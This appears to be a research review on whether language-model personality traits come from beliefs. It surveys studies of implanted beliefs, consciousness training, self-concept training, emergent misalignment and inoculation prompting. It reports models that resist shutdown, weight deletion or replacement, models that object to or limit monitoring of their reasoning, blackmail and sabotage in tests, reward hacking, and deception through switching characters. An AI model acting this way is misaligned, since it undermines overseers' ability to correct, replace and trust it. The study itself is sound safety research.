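- robustness, or whether it keeps to the fact when told to scrutinise its beliefs or when another model argues against it;
- internal representation, or whether its activations for the false statement resemble those for true ones.

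Editing the weights did badly throughout. Prompting got the model to use the fact in related tasks, but the model often gave it up under pressure. Only training on documents regularly produced beliefs that were both general and robust, but it worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet recognised the law as false when asked to find errors in a text.

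The internal evidence is harder to interpret. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true after either prompting or document training. The prompted models readily abandoned those claims, so a probe can suggest a belief that the model will abandon when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. These identified most of the falsehoods, missing only some of the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. But this doesn't prove that the models disbelieved them, because the probes may have picked up a quirk of the training documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

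Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 other facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The resulting beliefs were less robust to a user's doubts than those of models trained on documents about a single fact.

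Sutradhar and Roger also translated the models' mid-layer activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but rarely in the trained model, which suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the fact.

Neither study answers this question for personality. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts rather than connected systems of belief or values. Sutradhar and Roger tested some facts about the model's own situation, but measured only whether its behaviour changed. They don't claim that the model believed these facts, since it might just have been going along with what it was told. The beliefs about itself that a model acquires in training need to be tested separately.

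### Whose belief is it?

Even if a model's answers express a belief, it is unclear who or what holds it. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probability estimates from each line. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a case. Decisions and estimates still predicted each other to some extent when they came from different lines, but usually did so better when they came from the same line. So what looks like belief is partly common to every copy of the network and partly formed within one conversation.

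Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what holds a language model's beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin object that a chatbot service may switch to a different network partway through, and the new network receives the text but must build its own internal states from it. They therefore prefer to treat the holder as one network running in one conversation. They also take seriously the idea that the holder is a persona, because a conversation can drift from the helpful Assistant to a character that claims to be conscious, and each character is more coherent than the conversation as a whole.

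In a small experiment, researchers let Qwen3 32B drift away from the Assistant persona, then edited the stored activations from its earlier replies to move them back towards it, without changing the text of the conversation. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit and as a "language model" in all ten with it. A model's description of itself can therefore depend on activations left over from earlier in the conversation.

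What a model represents as true can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They made sure it still did so when the user had told the model to give opposite answers. They replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. By the end, the answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) had swapped places along this direction, while answers about general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly where they were.

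*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* seems to suggest the opposite. Models that played historical figures such as Darwin changed what they said, but their internal representations of truth changed little, whether the persona came from a prompt, examples or fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model malicious in general, changed these representations more, and more broadly. Framing may explain some of the difference between the role-playing results and those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found much weaker changes when the prompt clearly labelled its text as a science-fiction story. A request to play Darwin is also plainly a request for fiction.

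A model's beliefs about itself may therefore be among its least stable beliefs, at least in a long conversation about the model. Researchers who use such a belief to explain a questionnaire score should measure both under the same persona and at the same point in the conversation.

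## Does training in a new belief change a model's dispositions?

If an axiom explains part of a model's personality, teaching the axiom alone to a model should change how the model behaves. The training examples must not show the new behaviour, or the model could simply copy it. This test works only if language models can learn behaviour from statements.

### From a description to behaviour

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". The training included no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then prompted GPT-3 to answer English questions as Pangolin, and counted an answer as correct if it was in German.

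After training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. After training on 300 different wordings of each description, it did so 17% of the time. It was much better at reciting the descriptions than at acting on them. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that a model had to combine two facts, the best model behaved as described 9% of the time.

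GPT-3 is a weak model by today's standards, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that the inference also works in reverse. After training on descriptions of chatbots, models could identify from example replies which chatbot they were supposed to be.

However, "Pangolin replies in German" already describes the behaviour, whereas an axiom such as "My mistakes cannot be undone" doesn't. To conclude that it should check its work, a model would have to combine the axiom with other things it takes to be true or good.

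### Models that say they are conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained it on 600 short examples in which it says it is conscious and has feelings, while still calling itself an AI. They then tested it for 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention.

Many of the preferences changed. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AIs deserve moral consideration. The largest shifts concerned self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its thoughts. Its preferences about having a physical body and about people attacking it to find its weaknesses did not clearly change.

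Some of the model's new preferences carried over to its actions, but only when a prompt invited it to act on them. When a simulated user invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring, and it did so openly.

Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions, but by less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, whose answers express uncertainty about whether they are conscious, resembled the trained GPT-4.1 on several preferences without any of this training. This resemblance is only suggestive evidence, because Anthropic shapes Claude's character in many ways at once, any of which could have produced both the uncertainty and the preferences.

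A reader of the researchers' blog post tried something simple to find out where the new preferences came from. The reader asked the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad it would be to do various things to a "conscious AI". It rated deleting the AI's weights −4 and giving it moral consideration +5. Across the 20 preferences, these ratings had a correlation of .77 with the study's results. GPT-4.1 may therefore have already held that people should protect conscious AIs, and the training only added "I am one". (This was a single answer to a single prompt.)

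That would be an explanation by axiom, since one new premise, combined with a view the model already had, produces many preferences. But the correlation would be just as high if stories about conscious machines usually mention their fear of being switched off and the model repeats that association.

### Five answers to "What am I?"

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, wrote five definitions of what "I" refers to when a language model uses the word, and used them as premises that have different implications for the same event.

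| Name | What "I" refers to | When "I" end |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | These exact trained parameters | When no copy of them exists anywhere |
| Instance | This running process and its conversation | When the process ends, even if someone saves the conversation |
| Family | The whole line of models, including successors | When the line has no members left |
| Goal | The objective, whatever it is | When no system pursues it |
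| Preference | The stable preferences, whatever they are | When nothing has them |

For each definition, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 1,200 questions about identity. Claude Opus 5 then checked that no question or answer stated or implied a preference, intention, action or value judgement. Hao and Ho trained adapters on these dialogues to make 25 variants of five open models: gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B.

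In the main test, an operator proposes ending one attribute of the model's deployment, for example by replacing its parameters and deleting every old copy. The replacement would work equally well, and the operator lets the model decide.

Hao and Ho report that every kind of variant became more likely to reject the change that would end its own referent, by 45 percentage points for Weights, 52 for Instance, 27 for Family, 8 for Goal and 24 for Preference. They describe these as increases over the untrained models, but their results for the individual models don't support this. The rejection rates below, in percent, are averages of those results over the five models, with the rate for each variant's own referent in bold.

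| Training | Parameters | Running process | Model line | Goal | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 29 | 39 | 69 | 97 |
| Weights | **71** | 11 | 52 | 52 | 74 |
| Instance | 59 | **62** | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| Family | 5 | 3 | **82** | 33 | 41 |
| Goal | 11 | 4 | 38 | **69** | 64 |
| Preference | 23 | 9 | 71 | 76 | **91** |

Compared with the untrained models, the changes are +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. The published figures are much closer to the difference between each variant and the average of the other four. The untrained models are also an awkward baseline. They already rejected nearly every change to their preferences, which left almost no room for an increase, and the untrained gpt-oss refused to answer most of these questions. Without gpt-oss, the changes are +21, +29, +41, +16 and 0.

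Comparing the variants with one another is arguably fairer. They all had the same amount and kind of training, so only the definitions can explain the differences between them. The control adapter in *Persona Cartography* showed how much a model can change from training even when the content is supposed to change nothing.

Four of the five kinds of training lowered the average rejection rate, from 57% to between 33% and 54%. Training therefore doesn't seem to have increased self-protection in general, which would have raised the rejection rates for all five changes. This is clearest in the Family variants, which rejected the end of their model line 82% of the time but almost always let the operator delete their parameters. Their definition implies this difference, because the line survives the loss of one member.

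The Instance variants fit less well. They became more resistant to almost everything, and their resistance to ending the model line rose as much as their resistance to ending the process. Replacing a model's parameters might require a restart, but deleting other models in the line wouldn't affect the running process. The Goal variants are also a weak case, because the Instance and Preference variants both defended the goal more often.

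### Copies and carry-overs

Better evidence for inference comes from a scenario in which the operator shuts down the deployment, deletes its parameters and gives its work to another system. The Weights variants approved 74% of the time when the other system was an identical deployment, but only 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. A model that had merely learned to object to the deletion of its parameters would have objected in both cases. The Weights definition explains the difference, because the same parameters survive in the identical deployment.

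The Instance variants approved the two plans 11% and 5% of the time. Both plans end the "I" as these variants define it. The untrained models approved the plans 47% and 58% of the time, so they had no preference for an identical replacement.

In another scenario, the models ranked the three things they most wanted to carry over to a new deployment. The Weights variants ranked their exact parameters first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained models. The Family variants almost never ranked the archive of earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model) first. When Hao and Ho replaced the archive with the whole model series, including planned successors, the Family variants ranked that option first 63% of the time, compared with 8% for the untrained models. The Family definition implies this difference, because an archive of checkpoints isn't a family. If the variants had only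 learned a loose association with words about the model's lineage, both options should have attracted them.

Some of the variants' behavior doesn't follow from their definitions. All except Instance approved making a useless copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, up from 15% in the untrained models, although no definition implies that more copies are better. They also became more willing to copy an unrelated deployment. In Gemma, approval fell instead, from 69% before training to 12% or less afterwards.

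Hao and Ho also conclude that the models want to continue themselves in their successors, but the models' choices look more like a general view about how to configure successors than a wish to survive. The Family, Goal and Preference variants nearly always gave a successor their own referent. However, the untrained models did the same with their preferences, and the trained variants made similar choices when they set up a successor for an unrelated deployment.

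### Is it really inference?

The consciousness results don't seem to come from unusual training data disturbing the model in some general way. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to say that it was running on a toaster, its preferences hardly changed. When they retrained it on answers closer to its normal style, the consciousness effect became stronger, possibly because those answers were longer and included more about consciousness.

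Preferences could also have leaked into the training data. Hao and Ho filtered the questions and answers carefully, but they don't describe reviewing the reasoning that each base model wrote for its own training examples. The definitions aren't entirely neutral either. For example, "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere" uses the word "end," which rarely means anything good when applied to a person.

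Association is hard to rule out for the consciousness results because people have written a lot about conscious machines that don't want to die. They have written far less about machines that identify with their model family and don't care about their own parameters. An association detailed enough to explain all of the variants' choices would be hard to tell apart from inference.

Role-play is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences in mostly the same directions as the training did, and by more. Training may therefore have taught it to play a conscious AI. The character's belief could still explain the character's preferences, but both might disappear once someone asked the model to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues' test, in which another model argues against the implanted fact, would help show how firmly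 the variants hold their premises.

Even if the variants do reason from the trained premise, it can't fully explain their resistance to change. "I am my weights" and "I end when they are gone" don't imply that anyone should keep the weights. The model must also believe that ending is bad or be disposed to avoid it, and no training example supplied that belief or disposition. The premise explains which changes a variant resists, but not why it resists change at all.

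### Training on reactions

Identity and consciousness are quite far from neuroticism. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* studied beliefs much closer to it: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. The researchers trained models on a kind of behaviour, brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, and then tested for the belief. They wrote about 343 reactions for each belief, and these almost never named it.

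They then gave the models 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis used only question types that the training hadn't covered, such as how to cope, what one remembers and why an event happened. In ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the share of chosen replies that fitted the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

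Training usually raised the trained belief more than others with the same tone, which suggests that the models had not just become gloomier or more cheerful. The trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the choices with the same tone. It would have accounted for a third if training on "incapable", for example, had raised all three negative beliefs equally. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

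The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own. The researchers had predicted both effects. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect on behaviour.

There is also some evidence of a shared internal cause. The researchers estimated a direction in the activations using only the kind of question the models were trained on. Adding it to an untrained model also shifted answers to the other kinds of question. The largest of these shifts were 30% to 60% as big as those from training.

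The models didn't express a trained belief more in the situations it concerned, which doesn't fit so well with the idea that they had acquired a belief. Someone who feels incapable, for example, should react more strongly to an exam than to a quarrel with a friend. When the researchers subtracted how much Llama-3.1-8B favoured each reply without any particular situation, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the change may therefore be a general tendency to favour a certain kind of statement about oneself.

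### Beliefs about minds and the world

Developers often train chatbots to deny having feelings, which may also change what the models say about other minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, estimated this effect in three small models by removing the direction in their activations that makes them refuse harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of how much mind they have rose from 2.2 to 4.8. Their ratings for animals rose from 4.0 to 5.6, closer to the 6.3 that people give, and their ratings for humans didn't change significantly. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern.

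Kim and colleagues then steered the models with a "consciousness vector", the difference between a model's activations when it affirms that it is conscious and when it denies it. The effects were about twice as large. The models also answered 95 survey questions about religion, values, happiness and hope more like Americans do.

A single belief, "I have a mind", might explain all of these changes. Response bias might also explain them, because steering along a direction that separates "yes, I am" from "no, I'm not" may make a model more likely to agree with any statement. The steered models rated the minds of technological devices at 6.8, whereas people rate them at 1.9. Ratings of human minds stayed at about 7, which counts against a simple preference for high numbers, though these ratings had less room to rise. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the model's view of its own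 mind causes the other changes.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used reinforcement learning to train five small models to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" in a human-like way. They compared each human-like model with a version trained in the opposite direction, to control for the harm that extra training often does. The human-like versions did better on questions that invite flattery, but they answered less truthfully on a test of common misconceptions. The training rewarded the models for expressing feelings, so they may not have come to believe that they have them.

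Default models also have beliefs about the world, at least as measured by a questionnaire. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item version of Clifton's primals inventory. On average, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people do.

This fits poorly with the idea that world beliefs explain chatbots' trait scores. People who see the world as dangerous tend to score high on neuroticism, but default chatbots mostly score low on it. Post-training usually lowers neuroticism scores, yet the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as significantly less safe than the base model did. Chatbots' low neuroticism scores therefore probably don't come from a belief that the world is safe.

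Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried a system prompt built on four axioms from contemplative traditions: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It raised the models' belief that the world is safe, and their belief that it is alive, by about 0.6 standard deviations each, and changed their answers on more than half of the positions in a second survey. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent didn't affect its primals. But the axioms were in the prompt when the model answered, and the largest shifts mostly echoed them, so this is a much easier test than training in a new belief.

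### Teaching reasons or teaching conduct

If behaviour depends on beliefs, explaining to a model why it should act well ought to work better than showing it good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in tests that gave it a goal and a chance to achieve it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

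The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well in very similar situations. This lowered the rate of unethical acts only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking through its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant avoided the unethical act in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning seems to have caused most of the drop.

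The same improvement came from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. None of these conversations showed an AI in a dilemma of its own. Their quality mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have), the rate was 19%.

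In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But models trained on such documents answered somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe. A model can evidently learn facts about a character without fully applying them to itself.

These results favour training on reasons over training on conduct, but the examples with reasons also contained good conduct and may have been better in other ways. The model might also have learned a habit of thinking before it acts, which is closer to conscientiousness than to any particular belief. Hao and Ho's design separates premise from behaviour more cleanly, though in their scenarios the model only chooses an option.

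### No one seems to have measured the Big Five

These studies measured preferences, choices and behavior. A brief literature search found no study that taught a model a belief and then gave it a Big Five questionnaire.

Some studies give models personality tests after training, but the training doesn't teach a belief. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), adding a made-up word to an unsafe model's system prompt lowered its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores on the TRAIT benchmark and raised its extraversion and neuroticism scores. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4o take the Big Five Inventory as each of 100 personas. After training on insecure code, the share of answers at either end of the scale (1 or 5) rose from 30% to 60%. Training on secure code had no such effect. So training can change how a model uses a rating scale,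 which a researcher could mistake for a change in its traits.

The work on models trained on reactions comes closest to the missing study, because the researchers also gave those models established self-report scales. The scores moved up or down with the tone of the trained belief but didn't distinguish beliefs about worth, connection and competence. Ordinary trait scores may therefore be too coarse to show which belief a model has acquired, even when its choices and behaviour reveal it.

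Hao and Ho plan to release their variants, so anyone could give them a Big Five questionnaire. Their definitions imply almost nothing about parties, tidiness or sympathy, which such questionnaires cover. If a variant's scores changed on all five traits, that would suggest the training had altered its character more broadly, and would weaken the case that it merely drew conclusions from a premise.

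## Are traits inferences about the character being played?

Training a model on first-person reactions can shift it towards a belief that the reactions almost never state, perhaps because a reaction is evidence about the person who has it. Marks and colleagues base a general theory of chatbots, the persona selection model, on this kind of inference.

Pre-training teaches a network a huge range of characters, which leaves open what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. In this theory, every post-training example is evidence. Hypotheses about the Assistant gain weight if they made the example likely, and lose weight if they made it unlikely. (Statements about the Assistant in the training data count as evidence too.) The result is still a range of possible Assistants, which a prompt can narrow further. This is Bayes' rule:

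P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(character) is the prior, the weight a character had before the example.

In an invented case, the network gives a careful Assistant a prior of 0.98 and a malicious one 0.02. The careful Assistant would write insecure code unasked with a probability of 0.001, the malicious one with a probability of 0.5. After one example of unasked-for insecure code,

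P(malicious) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98) ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a security tool, and each Assistant would comply with probability 0.9. The two 0.9s cancel out, so the probability of malice stays at 0.02.

On this view, a trait follows from a belief. For example, the Assistant acts maliciously because the network believes the Assistant is malicious. This belief is unusual because it tends to make itself true. The network holds it, not the Assistant, much as a novelist can know that a character is a coward while the character thinks he is brave. "My mistakes cannot be undone" would be the Assistant's belief, while "the Assistant is an anxious person" would be the network's. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to networks, but their theory requires the network to have something very like a belief.

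The theory that traits are inferences about the character being played predicts which traits should occur together. If training makes one trait more likely, it should also make other traits common among characters with that trait more likely. Without such predictions, "the Assistant is kind because the network takes it to be kind" sounds as circular as the explanations Boag criticised in human psychology.

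### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model malicious more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a chatbot on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The chatbot began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

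*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* repeated the insecure-code training on four models, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o rated the alignment of their answers to the eight questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
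| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The result is clearer in the two GPT models. In the Qwen models, even secure code lowered the ratings and made many answers incoherent, so general damage to the models probably explains part of the drop.

Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of person would slip a vulnerability into someone's code without being asked. A malicious, subversive or sarcastic person fits better than a competent, ethical assistant. They explain a stranger result the same way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answers other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. The bird names and the number of states are related only because the same kind of person would give both answers.

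The rates of misalignment also show that Bayes' rule can't be taken literally here. In the invented case, a second example would raise the probability of malice above 0.999, yet training on 6,000 real examples produced misaligned answers only 6% to 20% of the time. A malicious character need not answer every question maliciously, and the network may also assign some probability to characters who are malicious only when writing code.

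A better test changes what the behaviour is evidence of. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes such a test by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is marked. Reward hacking can also lead to broader misalignment. When they first trained the model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad, the broader misalignment disappeared. Bayes' rule implies this result if the documents made hacking about as likely from a good character as from a bad one.

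### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea to prevent the problem. The developer keeps the bad examples but adds a training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt after training. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Two papers with almost the same title introduced the method. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that only prompts with a suitable meaning worked. They offer a more mechanical explanation, in which training does less to build the trait into the model generally if the prompt already brings it out. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, accordingly recommend choosing the instruction that brings out the most of the bad trait, and the least of the good one, before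 training. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), they also found that prompts that elicit the bad trait more strongly tend to inoculate better.

These explanations are hard to separate. If a prompt makes insecure code likely from a well-meaning Assistant, the code is no longer evidence of malice, but training also has less to change. Anthropic's "vaccine", which adds an evil persona vector during training, works without any prompt to excuse the behaviour. This slightly favours the mechanical explanation, although the vector could also be temporarily supplying the malicious character, so that the network's model of the Assistant doesn't have to change.

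Inoculation may confine a trait instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data would otherwise lead them to identify as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", 6% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 11% without inoculation. After training with another prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, models identified as Hitler only when that prompt was included, and did so in 90% of those answers.

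This fits persona selection, since the network could have learned that the Assistant plays Hitler when asked to play someone from the 20th century. The instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, harmless and honest, also made misaligned answers more common. That is harder to explain, because the instruction should be evidence that the Assistant is good. But its wording resembles the first inoculation prompt, so it may have accidentally triggered the misaligned answers.

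*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when it puts the network in an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. This internal similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

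### Is there a character inside the network?

If training selects characters the network already represents, it should strengthen those representations. Marks and colleagues cite Miles Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in GPT-4o after misalignment training. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, and steering with it increased or reduced the misalignment.

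Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Misalignment training amplified features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to bypass a model's safety training, and it weakened features for being an assistant. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

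Nadaf's experiment is stricter because it fixed the relevant directions before any misalignment training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, these differences gave largely the same few directions. Nadaf then either removed these directions from the activations or added them.

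| Model | Misaligned answers | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Same, with the directions removed throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, with the directions added | up to 45.4% | 0% |

This is close to showing mediation, because blocking the representation of a reckless speaker blocked the effect of training. However, removing the directions from a model that had already become misaligned reduced the misalignment by only about 36%, so after training the misalignment didn't depend on that representation alone.

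Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's capacity to play any bad character, leaving it with no narrow behavior to generalize from. The directions also come from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that pre-training supplied them.

*The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction that tracks how strongly a model is expressing its default persona, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant lies at one end of this direction, near helpful and professional human characters, and that steering the other way seems to make models stop identifying as AI assistants. The same direction exists in the base models, where it represents Assistant-like people.

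Well-defined tasks and requests for technical explanations keep a model near the Assistant end. It drifts away when a user pushes it to reflect on its own processes, asks for writing in another voice, or confides something painful. Its position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. That is surprising if the network is accumulating evidence about a character, although each user message depends on the conversation so far.

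Nadaf's directions overlapped with an Assistant direction (average cosine .565), but removing only the part that didn't overlap still reduced misalignment to zero. Misalignment therefore isn't simply a move away from the Assistant.

Other evidence for reuse is less specific. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion work as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, and treats this as evidence for persona selection. The finding shows that post-training didn't create the representations, but it doesn't show that post-training selects among them. Marks and colleagues themselves warn that features inherited from pre-training may just be the easiest to interpret.

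### Is a new persona the right explanation?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misaligned models haven't switched to an evil persona. They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 user prompts were from the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no such difference when they prompted a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it.

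The −.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the layer that worked best. But other results support the same conclusion. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of .77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −.04. Nadaf did find that three misaligned models had moved in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on advice.

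These findings count heavily against a single switch from good to evil. They don't rule out a more local inference, such as "this Assistant gives reckless advice when people ask for advice", whose effect would fade as questions became less like the training data. But anyone proposing such an inference has to specify beforehand how local it will be, and distance from the training data already predicts the fading without any reference to characters.

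*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that harmful training also damages the network's ability to tell characters apart. As on the Big Five Inventory, GPT-4o's in-character answers to a morality questionnaire became more extreme. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same persona became less consistent in all four models. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 personas varied along about 10% fewer effective dimensions in the final layer, though the difference was tiny in most layers.

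The misaligned models' answers also differed from those the original models gave when playing toxic characters. The original models' scores for care and fairness fell in those roles, while most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, gave high scores to nearly everything. That could be response bias, so the scores may reflect how the models use the scale more than who they are playing.

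### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A common objection is that persona selection explains results only after they are known. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left models friendly, proponents could have said that the network had inferred a careless but well-meaning programmer.

The invented example shows this. Suppose the priors are 0.93 for a careful Assistant, 0.05 for a careless one and 0.02 for a malicious one, and the careless one writes insecure code 10% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of malice is now 0.63 and that of carelessness is 0.31. If the priors were 0.20 for carelessness and 0.002 for malice, carelessness would be much more probable than malice. Nobody knows the real priors, so one can choose them to fit either result.

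The objection is weaker for insecure code. The trained model fills in only a few lines of a program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability, which looks more deliberate than ordinary sloppiness. The theory also requires only that the model become more malicious than the original, not that most of its answers be malicious. The bird names are harder to dismiss, because few people today use archaic names for birds. Still, the objection will stand until someone estimates these probabilities from a base model and predicts the effect of a new training set before training on it.

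### Agency outside the Assistant

Even if the Assistant is a character, that character may not explain everything the chatbot does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. At the other, the Assistant is just a mask for a network with its own goals.

In between, the network might learn a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the chatbot to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, since Bob really doesn't know about them, but the chatbot still misleads its users. A questionnaire could correctly score both characters as honest and miss the deception.

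Marks and colleagues also found a preference in text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as the user. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model likes (heads) and a harmful one (tails), and had the model continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model chose the two about equally often. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over into the user's text, but a network with preferences of its own would produce the same result.

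*On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether a model has a "functional self", a lasting set of values, preferences and habits that need not involve consciousness. Such a self might differ from the Assistant, be the same as it, or not exist, in which case the Assistant is just the default role. One proposed test measures how much training it takes to remove each trait, on the assumption that central traits are the hardest to remove. If warmth took far more training to remove from the Assistant than from an equally warm fictional character, that would suggest the Assistant is more than a role.

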